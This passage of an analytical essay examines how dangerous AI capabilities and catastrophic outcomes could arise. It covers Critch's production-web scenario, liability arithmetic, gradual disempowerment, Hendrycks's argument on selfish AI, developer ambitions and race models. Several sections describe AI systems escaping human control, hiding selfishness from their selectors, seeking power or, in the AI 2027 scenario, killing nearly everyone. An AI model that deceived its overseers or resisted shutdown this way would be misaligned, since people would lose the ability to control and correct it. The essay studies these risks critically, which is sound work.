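4. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with one another, because they close deals fastest. With robotic factories, they no longer need anything from companies outside the network. One of them builds an engineering assistant, which improves the management software.
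5. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail.
6. Goods become cheap and plentiful. Competition law looks for harm to consumers and finds none, while board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them.
7. People eventually agree that the firms are working against humanity's survival, but by then they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them. The firms go on to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

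The story could fail at any of these seven steps. If each had an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole chain would have a chance of about 21 per cent. Critch retells the story with different details to show that it doesn't depend on the original ones. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the automated firms, and the others either follow or lose importance. When people ask their governments to shut the network down, the governments find they would have to fight a civil war against everyone who depends on it.

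Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever people or firms carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to hold one person back. The retellings answer the doubt about the early steps, since firms could automate in almost any order. They address the last step less convincingly, because it is the same in every version.

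Competition explains why firms automate, but not why automated firms would destroy what their owners need to live. A firm whose software faithfully served its shareholders could be just as fast, and it would have a reason to protect the oxygen they breathe. Critch explains the destruction by supposing that the firms' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters, tuned in the early boom to produce good business results. His story therefore depends on a failure of alignment as well as competition, unless most of the damage falls on other people, in which case even software that faithfully served shareholders would cause it.

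### Intended tools and unintended outcomes

In the production web scenario, nobody is surprised by what the software can do. Companies sell management and engineering assistants because they can do that work, but they don't intend for people to lose control of production, which is the eventual outcome.

Researchers would need different evidence to show that an outcome was unintended than to show that a capability was. For a capability, they would compare what a model can do with what its developers trained it to do. An outcome could be unintended even if developers had intended and advertised every capability involved, so researchers would also have to study firms, customers and governments.

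Several of these arguments show only that outcomes can be unintended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe chose the example of the railways because the trains worked as intended. The first part of *What failure looks like* describes what happens when institutions use powerful tools to pursue poor measures of success. The second part goes further by describing systems that seek influence although nobody asked for that, but this is mainly a propensity rather than a capability. These arguments do little to explain where a skill such as writing exploits comes from.

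These accounts can still be combined with the by-product argument. Training on ordinary work may give a model a hazardous skill, and competition may then give the firm a reason to release it anyway. How strong that reason is depends on who bears the harm.

### Who bears the cost

Suppose that a product improvement earns a firm $2 million but causes $10 million in expected harm, spread equally across 100 parties, including the firm. The firm bears $0.1 million of the harm, so it gains $1.9 million. The other 99 parties lose a total of $9.9 million, which makes the net loss for everyone $8 million.

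If each of the 100 parties is a firm with a similar improvement to make, each gains 1.9 by going ahead, whatever the others do. When they all go ahead, each earns 2 but loses 0.1 from each of the 100 improvements, which leaves it 8 worse off than if none had. The result is the same whether or not the firms know about the harm, because a self-interested firm would go ahead even after doing this sum.

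The result assumes that nobody makes the firm pay for the harm it does to others and that the parties can't make and enforce an agreement. The table relaxes the first assumption.

| What the firm has to pay for | Expected cost to the firm | Net gain to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own share of the harm | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Also a tenth of other people's losses | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| Also a fifth of other people's losses | 2.08 | −0.08 |
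| All losses, but the harm is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing 10,000, and the firm has only 500 to lose | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The firm would hold back if it expected to pay for about a fifth of the damage, so courts would not have to be very good to change its decision. But the last row shows why liability works poorly for catastrophes. A firm can't lose more than it has, so a small firm may gain from a gamble that would bankrupt it, even if the courts always find it liable. In this example, the threat of a lawsuit outweighs the profit only if the firm has assets of more than 2,000. A law requiring the firm to buy full insurance in advance would work better, if an insurer could estimate the risk. Liability also fails if nobody can show which firm did the damage, and in the production web the courts don't recognise any damage until it is too late.

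If all 100 parties could instead make a binding agreement to hold back, each would be 8 better off than if all went ahead. They would have to watch for cheating, because anyone who broke the agreement would gain 1.9. A group of 21 would gain from a ban among its own members even if the other 79 ignored it, because each improvement by a member earns that member 2 and costs the group 2.1. But if each member that held back also lost sales worth 3 to firms outside the group, the group would need at least 51 members. States in Christiano's story face this competitive difficulty when they put on the brakes and then fall behind economically and militarily.

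Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that liability and regulation can often solve such problems within a country, where the usual obstacle is that regulators lack money and skill. But no authority can enforce a bargain between countries. They quote the US defence official Bob Work, who said his country would probably build fully autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed. However, they also cite treaties on missile defence and ozone-depleting chemicals as evidence that rivals can sometimes agree.

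The equal split of the harm also matters, because the firm would have no reason to go ahead if a fifth or more of the harm fell on the firm or on customers who would leave. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats where the harm falls as a separate feature of a risk, called reach, which can be internal or external. Chin rightly lists intent separately, because a company can harm strangers knowingly or harm itself unknowingly.

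### Danger that accumulates

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a more general argument that harms add up. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she distinguishes decisive risk, in which one abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system destroys humanity's prospects, from accumulative risk. On the accumulative view, smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and public trust, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this process to the buildup of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

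A decisive catastrophe spreads from one source to nearly every part of society, and nothing can contain it. An accumulative one has many sources, each of which affects only some institutions at first, but the effects combine and reinforce one another. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040, in which AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere and fake evidence has made public argument almost impossible. A cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into wars.

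These figures are part of a thought experiment, not forecasts. The scenario also depends on people who mean harm, since somebody orchestrates the cyberattack, and private laboratories have been using AI to make deadlier pathogens. Society's fragility, however, accumulates without anyone intending it. Both decisive and accumulative risks can therefore arise whether a dangerous capability is pursued deliberately or results from many small decisions. A company could set out to build superintelligence and do gradual damage on the way, and a series of modest product updates could end in one sudden disaster.

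Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies worldwide. This connectedness is a good reason to expect a shock to spread, but a weaker reason to think that recovery would be impossible, as an existential risk requires.

### Institutions that stop needing people

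In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a mechanism that could make the loss permanent. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people.

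Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money from wages. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, income goes to whoever owns the AI, and production shifts towards what those owners spend it on. People might still be rich in absolute terms for a time, while having less and less influence over what the economy produces. In a worse case, automated industries outbid them for land and energy.

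States have relied on their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that this reliance led governments to extend schooling and political rights. They also note that states that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI profits and policed the streets with machines would depend on its people even less, and there would be no human officer to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. The oil states are evidence for this argument, but not conclusive evidence. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of oil wealth, perhaps partly because it had strong institutions first and still taxes its workers.

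The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have so far needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems also create, select and pass on ideas, an ideology could keep spreading after ruining the people who held it.

Institutions might keep each other in check. For example, governments could tax automated firms and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this wouldn't solve the problem, because people living on government payments would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Firms could also use their new wealth to lobby against the tax. These are risks, but redistribution might still work, since people would still have votes when the government introduced it.

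The paper assumes no sudden jumps in AI capability, and it argues that the drift can occur while each system successfully follows its own instructions. The drift could therefore happen even if developers intended every skill involved.

### Selection and domestication

A different argument is that competition will shape the AI systems themselves. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that they will evolve by natural selection and become selfish. Boudry and Friederich summarise his reasoning in *The Selfish Machine?* before disputing it. The biologist Richard Lewontin wrote in 1970 that natural selection needs only three conditions, which are that individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems vary, some sell better than others, and developers base new versions on successful old ones. In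 nature, selection usually favours creatures that look after themselves, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances. Hendrycks expects the same of AI because firms and governments will adopt whichever agents do best against their rivals, and he thinks those agents will tend to deceive people and seek power.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have produced meek, obedient dogs by refusing to breed from aggressive ones. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. So far, people decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw, and they can select against selfishness. AI also evolves less blindly than wild animals, because engineers make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from their competitors. If AI systems escaped this control and copied themselves while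 competing for computing power, they would be like domestic animals gone feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree that Hendrycks would then have a point.

The Price equation, which describes how unrewarded traits spread in training, implies that a trait becomes more common among AI products if the products with more of it tend to sell or get copied more. Hendrycks thinks more selfish products will tend to succeed commercially, while Boudry and Friederich think customers, regulators and courts will prevent this. They cite aviation, which has become much safer despite fierce competition between airlines. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.

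In aviation, however, the customers are on the plane. They bear much of the harm from a crash and can choose another airline, so market pressure discourages carelessness fairly well. An AI agent that gets its owner a better price by deceiving a stranger harms someone who isn't the customer, so the customer may buy another agent like it. Boudry and Friederich allow for regulation and liability as well as consumer choice, but the cost-sharing calculation assumes that regulation and liability are absent. Their reply therefore depends on how well institutions enforce both.

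Breeders can also select only against traits they can see. A system that understood how people were choosing might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would have to be selfish already, so selection for deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't rule out that training produces selfishness in some other way.

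Domestication is a better answer to worries about AI systems' goals than to worries about their capabilities. Boudry and Friederich note that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, because people have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. In discussing opaque technology, they also describe how breeders who knew nothing of genes sometimes accidentally produced poisonous potatoes, because a dormant gene had become active again. These breeders controlled every plant's reproduction and were only trying to grow a better crop.

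### Whether people would resist

All these scenarios assume that people fail to stop what is happening to them. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that this is their main weakness. He says that Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues both leave out conflict and organised resistance. Their feedback loops only make things worse, he argues, whereas real societies also have negative feedback, in which a harm provokes a reaction that reduces it. He also objects that they assume AI spreads fairly uniformly, though the United States, China and the European Union already regulate it differently.

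Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, the Swing Riots against threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. He expects similar conflicts over AI, perhaps between people whose living depends on it and people who have lost theirs to it. Resistance might even begin before the technology that provokes it exists. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life caused by the belief that transformative AI is near. Such a break may then speed up, slow or stop the development of that AI.

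Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair to the two papers. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes protests, riots and wars, and her diagram of accumulating risk has dips for local recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and revolution, and explain why each would lose force as people lost their economic and military importance. Jedlička grants that they touch on revolt, but calls the treatment peripheral. He is right that resistance never succeeds for long in either account. In Kasirzadeh's, it mostly adds to the damage, as when citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it.

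The charge mostly doesn't apply to Critch and Christiano, whom Jedlička doesn't discuss. Both include public demands for change and explain why those demands fail, though each author stipulates the failure. In his later *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano imagines a society that handles AI more competently than he expects. The story still ends badly, partly because he also makes the technical problem harder than he expects.

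The timing of resistance matters most. The mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe weakens strikes only after employers can do without the strikers. Until then, workers can still stop production and voters can still change the law, so early resistance would have a real chance. But people may have little reason to resist early. In a simplified economic model in the same paper, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Workers would therefore be getting richer while strikes could be most effective. The best answer to this is Jedlička's idea that people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened to them. The writers' strike is a modest example.

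His older cases show that new machines provoke conflict, but not that conflict stops their adoption, and he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt. His criticism is therefore a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or the same everywhere, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could happen.

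The criticism also has little to do with how dangerous capabilities arise. Public anger could lead to the liability laws and agreements that would change a firm's calculation, and it might persuade governments to limit what developers train. Otherwise, it would mainly affect how people use AI. For example, a union could keep AI out of a film studio, but a developer could still train its next model to fix bugs for paying customers, and that model could also learn to exploit bugs.

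## What developers say they are trying to build

The companies that train the most capable models have said for years, in charters, speeches and filings to investors, that they want to build systems that match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. This goal goes well beyond wanting better products, which is all the accretion account requires of developers. Supporters of the deliberate-pursuit account believe the companies.

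### From Good to *AI 2027*

The British statistician I. J. Good made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), before any of these companies existed. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and so on. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good opened the paper by writing that human survival depended on building one early.

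The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a simple growth formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*,

where *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and *R* how strongly it resists improvement. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Once the system does much of the work, *O* rises with *I*. If *O* is proportional to *I* and *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* also rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel and progress continues at a steady pace. Bostrom thought rapid growth likely enough that the leading project might gain a lasting advantage over the rest of the world, which would give several projects a reason to race for it.

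*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains models mainly to speed up its own research. An early model makes progress in training methods 50 per cent faster. In March 2027, 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer quadruple the pace, and by September a model better than any human researcher makes a year's progress in about a week. Its successors kill nearly everyone in one of the scenario's two endings, while in the other the company slows down in time to prevent this.

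Even in "AI 2027", the best-known story of a company deliberately pursuing powerful AI, hacking skill is a by-product. The fictional company, OpenBrain, trains its first research model to program and browse the web, and the same exercises teach it to break into systems. Accounts of deliberate pursuit and accounts of unintended emergence can therefore explain in the same way how training produces such a skill but differ on why developers run the training.

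### Charters, targets and budgets

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and says it will try to build such systems directly. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of having an AI system that could do the work of a research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail to meet these goals. He also put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over the coming years, roughly a hundred times its 2025 revenue.

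Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Legg also led *From AGI to ASI*, a 57-page report that Google DeepMind published in June 2026 on how AI might go from human level to superintelligence. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press, the researchers set the threshold for superintelligence at about what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years. They argue that AI could reach it even if no single model exceeded human level, because a thousand copies that multiplied tenfold each year would become 100 million in five years. This is a forecast, not a plan, and the researchers list several obstacles. But Google is paying for much of what the forecast requires. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned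 to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion.

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta's systems had slowly begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He wants to give everyone a personal superintelligence. Later that year he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk.

Chinese developers have stated similar aims. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. Alibaba had by then committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, said in interviews in 2023 and 2024 that the company was pursuing AGI and had no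 immediate plans to focus on applications.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing an American company makes before it sells shares to the public, describes the company's aim in milder terms. It gives Anthropic's legal purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, which could describe almost any AI firm. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the core business plan in the filing as "closing the loop", which means recursive self-improvement, or using AI systems to build better ones. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

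The developers' aims differ in wording and probably in substance. A personal assistant for everyone is a different product from an automated laboratory, and "AGI" is vague enough for a company to announce it early or postpone it indefinitely. Altman's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is much easier to check, and it closely resembles OpenBrain's strategy.

### The charge against Anthropic

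On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first". The Center says in its preamble that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but it criticises Anthropic in particular for exploiting a reputation for safety. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center also accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropping in February 2026 its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

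In *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners. Some want AI built as fast as possible, so they can hardly object to speed itself, and few have inside knowledge of Anthropic's plans. The number of signatories strengthens the moral complaint, but evidence that Anthropic is racing has to come from what the company has written and done.

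Anthropic answered in general terms. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports a spokesperson as saying that the company had tried to show that a firm can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and to get companies to compete on safety, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top". In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He called on the whole industry to improve models more slowly. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he defended the strategy by pointing out that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months. That is real restraint, but delaying a release limits customers' use of a model, not the company's internal use.

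Amodei addressed internal use twelve days after the statement appeared. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes his offer that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the offer is like slowing to 85. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

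Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days makes sense only if it means to use each new model to develop its successors from the fifteenth day. Amodei describes the wait as a first small step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, though people can disagree about whether it is worth anything. He and his critics agree that Anthropic is using AI to build more capable AI, but disagree about how far and how fast the process should go.

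### How far AI speeds up AI research

Announced goals alone are not enough to support the deliberate-pursuit account. If automation doesn't speed up research, companies could aim for an intelligence explosion for decades without achieving one.

According to figures published by Anthropic and reported by Fortune (2026) in June, the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to its software, and Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. But programming is only one part of research. If it used to take 40 per cent of a project's time and has become eight times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the project needs 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65 of the original time, so it goes about one and a half times as fast. This is another example of Amdahl's law, and the slow part may be an experiment that has to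 wait for available chips.

Researchers' impressions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial in 2025, the nonprofit evaluator METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and let them use AI tools on about half. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools but believed they had been about 20 per cent faster. The tools have since improved so much that the 19 per cent figure is out of date, but the programmers' error is still a reason to measure the speed-up.

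In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score to compare models over time, had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. On 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the October report by calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

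AI could be a major factor in a laboratory's progress even if that progress has not sped up. If the laboratory's index rises by 10 points every quarter, people might have produced all 10 three years ago but only 6 now that the easy improvements have run out, with AI supplying the other 4. This is Bostrom's case of resistance rising along with effort. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant something weaker than the protesters outside Anthropic's offices do. The News International describes the approach as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, whereas the protesters want a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI autonomously.

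The October report is better evidence about speed, because it relies on a score tracked over time and because a company in a race has little to gain from reporting that it hasn't accelerated. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining a faster release schedule, and a company can release models more often without improving them more quickly. But an index can miss an acceleration that has only just begun. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that it may not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred".

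### The safety-race model

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied how such a race affects caution in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is *c* − *s*. The fastest team wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability equal to that team's *s*, regardless of how much safety the other teams chose.

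A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it finds losing as bad as disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To overtake a leader who has chosen safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking therefore pays when

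*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*.

If the leader's lead, Δ, is at least as large as the enmity, *e*, it can be perfectly safe and still stay in front. Otherwise, it can stay in front only by lowering its safety to Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60 per cent, and it falls to zero when *e* is 0.2 or less.

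More teams raise the risk of disaster, because the top two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is total, the average chance of disaster is 2 in 3 with two teams and 3 in 4 with three. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information also tends to increase the danger, because teams that learn they are nearly equal in capability cut almost all their safety precautions.

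In this model, every team intends to race, and although none wants the disaster, they all foresee it and accept the risk, which is one of the grades of intention set out earlier. Unlike the firm in the cost-sharing example, which went ahead because 99 per cent of the harm fell on other people, the winner here would suffer the whole disaster. It still cuts safety because otherwise a rival would win. Courts could do little about this, since no penalty they could impose would be much worse than the disaster itself.

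OpenAI foresaw the problem in its charter, where it promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first and to help that project instead. In the model's terms, that is a promise to act as if *e* were near zero. The company's later behaviour looks more like the race. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that in June 2026 both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, and in the same fortnight released flagship models and filed to sell shares. A team in the model would do much the same, because it would welcome a slowdown by everyone but could give up only a little speed alone. That would also explain why Amodei offers 14 days but wants the law to require at least 60.

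Amodei would dispute the model's assumption that safety only slows a company down. If customers prefer a careful company, it earns more and can spend more on research, so caution might help it win. Anthropic's rapid growth shows that a reputation for caution need not ruin a firm. Its decision in February to drop its unilateral pause commitments suggests that this advantage doesn't extend to pausing while others continue. The model also leaves out how AI systems acquire particular skills, because it represents all danger as a single number, *s*.

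### Marketing and revenue

A sceptic can reply that companies talk about superintelligence because it sells, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department called "existential risk". According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), MIT Technology Review made a similar point in milder terms, describing years of careful messaging that included a speech in which the co-founder Jack Clark told bankers and economists that the singularity had already begun. Investors were being asked to value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

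This is a good reason to discount speeches, but it can't explain all the evidence. The ambition came before there was anything to sell. Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, and DeepMind's founders announced their aim two years later, when many researchers found it embarrassing. OpenAI wrote its charter two years before its first commercial product. Altman also wrote privately to Elon Musk in May 2015, in an email later made public through a lawsuit, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He was recruiting a backer, so he was still promoting the idea, though not to customers.

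The other half of the objection is harder to answer. Even if the founders were sincere, ordinary demand might have produced the same systems. Anthropic's accounts, as summarised in 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, allow a rough test:

| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure costs as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 1,056% |
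| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 160% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% |

In 2023 Anthropic spent more than ten times its revenue on computing. Its existing products could not justify that, and its investors were betting on something much larger. By 2026 revenue from customers covered its computing costs. The article puts future computing commitments at over $530 billion across eight to ten years, or $53 billion to $66 billion a year. Mowshowitz puts the total nearer $800 billion. He also reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year. On the lower total, the annual commitments are slightly less than the company's current annual revenue. A purely commercial firm that expected to keep growing might sign the same contracts.

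Spending was therefore good evidence of unusual ambition in the early years but is weak evidence now. Even the early losses are ambiguous, because investors often fund years of losses in the hope of ordinary profits. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is clearer evidence that some investors will fund the goal of superintelligence itself. The company announced that superintelligence would be its only product and raised about $3 billion within a year while selling nothing.

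The technical history also supports both accounts. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper about translation, the sort of product improvement that the accretion account predicts. OpenAI then invested early in making such models much larger, and its stated goal of AGI gave it a reason to do so before there was a market. Google already had a capable conversational model in 2021 and was holding it back from release, so commercial firms would probably have built similar models without OpenAI's early investment, though nobody knows whether it would have taken them one more year or five.

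Comparing firms is of limited help because nearly every developer near the frontier professes the same ambition. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, has largely not pursued AGI, and through 2025 its models trailed the leaders. The deliberate-pursuit account predicts this, but Cohere also had far less money, which would have held it back regardless of its goals. DeepSeek, with a stated goal of AGI and little interest in products, came close to the frontier in early 2025, though it could build on methods that others had published.

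### General ambition and specific hazards

The documents are most informative about general skill. A company that sets out to build AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work is aiming for broad ability, and its executives can't later call that ability an accident. Companies pay experts to break into their networks and to study dangerous viruses, so the same goal also covers some hazardous skills, though the developer may not have noticed this.

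Developers are aware that their models could develop dangerous capabilities. According to an article on a Chinese business site, Anthropic's filing lists weapons development, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour and recursive self-improvement among its safety risks. Lawyers include even unlikely risks in such filings, so the list shows only that the company considered these hazards. Companies' internal safety rules are stronger evidence that they foresee dangerous capabilities, because the rules set out what to do when those capabilities appear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing models for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and to adding safeguards when a model crosses set thresholds.

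The same framework also tracks AI self-improvement as a hazard. OpenAI places its highest threshold, "Critical", at fully automated AI research, and one sign of it is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. Six months after OpenAI published the framework, Altman announced the goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI may not expect this researcher to be superhuman, and it promises safeguards, but it is trying to build a capability that it classes as dangerous. For automated AI research, then, the deliberate-pursuit account doesn't rely on inferring a specific hazard from a developer's general ambitions.

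For hacking and biology, readers still have to infer a developer's intent, and charters aren't enough to infer it from. Two companies with the same mission could train on quite different tasks, and perhaps only one would pay for exercises in writing exploits. Whether a developer aimed at a skill depends on which tasks it put into training and which results it rewarded. Companies publish little about this beyond short remarks, such as Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its hacking skill.

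## Dangerous discoveries in earlier technologies

Dangerous discoveries are better documented for older technologies than for AI. Letters, patents and government files often show what people were looking for when they found something dangerous, and in several of the best-known cases they were looking for something else.

### Nerve agents

In the 1930s Gerhard Schrader led a group of chemists at the German conglomerate I.G. Farben who were trying to make new insecticides, not weapons. *Why use a Novichok*, a London Review of Books review of Dan Kaszeta's history of nerve agents, explains that most pesticides then required hydrocarbons, and Germany had no oil. *What are nerve agents* (Cotton, 2018) says the chemists wanted something cheaper and better than nicotine. In 1936 they made a compound that killed insects very effectively but was so toxic to people that Schrader ended up in hospital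 and farmers could never have used it. The group could perhaps have expected this toxicity, because two Berlin chemists had reported in 1932 that related compounds affected their own breathing and eyesight.

Jeffrey Lockwood, who has studied the use of insects in war, writes that a Nazi decree required inventors to report anything with military potential. Schrader reported the compound, now called tabun, and the army gave him a new laboratory, where he discovered the more toxic sarin in 1938. Sarin is harder than tabun to classify as an unintended discovery. Schrader was still doing pesticide research, but the London Review of Books argues that by then he must have known what the army would do with his results. In 1942 the high command ordered factories for tabun. Germany filled thousands of shells and bombs with it but never used them in battle.

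Much the same thing happened in Britain after the war, when specialists already knew what this family of chemicals could do. Around 1952, chemists at a subsidiary of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) made Amiton, a pesticide meant mainly for killing mites. ICI passed the compound to Porton Down, the government's chemical-weapons laboratory, probably in late 1952 or early 1953. The company put Amiton on the market in 1954 and withdrew it about four years later because it was too dangerous to people.

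From 1951 the Ministry of Supply wrote to chemical and drug companies to ask about anything unusually toxic, and in 1953 it told them that the growth of research had made unexpected poisons much more likely to turn up. It foresaw this kind of discovery and had arranged to collect the results, though it couldn't have named the company or the compound in advance.

Military chemists in Britain and the United States then deliberately searched for more toxic relatives of Amiton, and these compounds became known as the V-series. In 1956 Britain decided not to mass-produce nerve agents. In 1957 the US Army chose VX from about 50 V-series compounds for large-scale production. Cotton says an ICI laboratory made VX, while the London Review of Books credits Porton Down.

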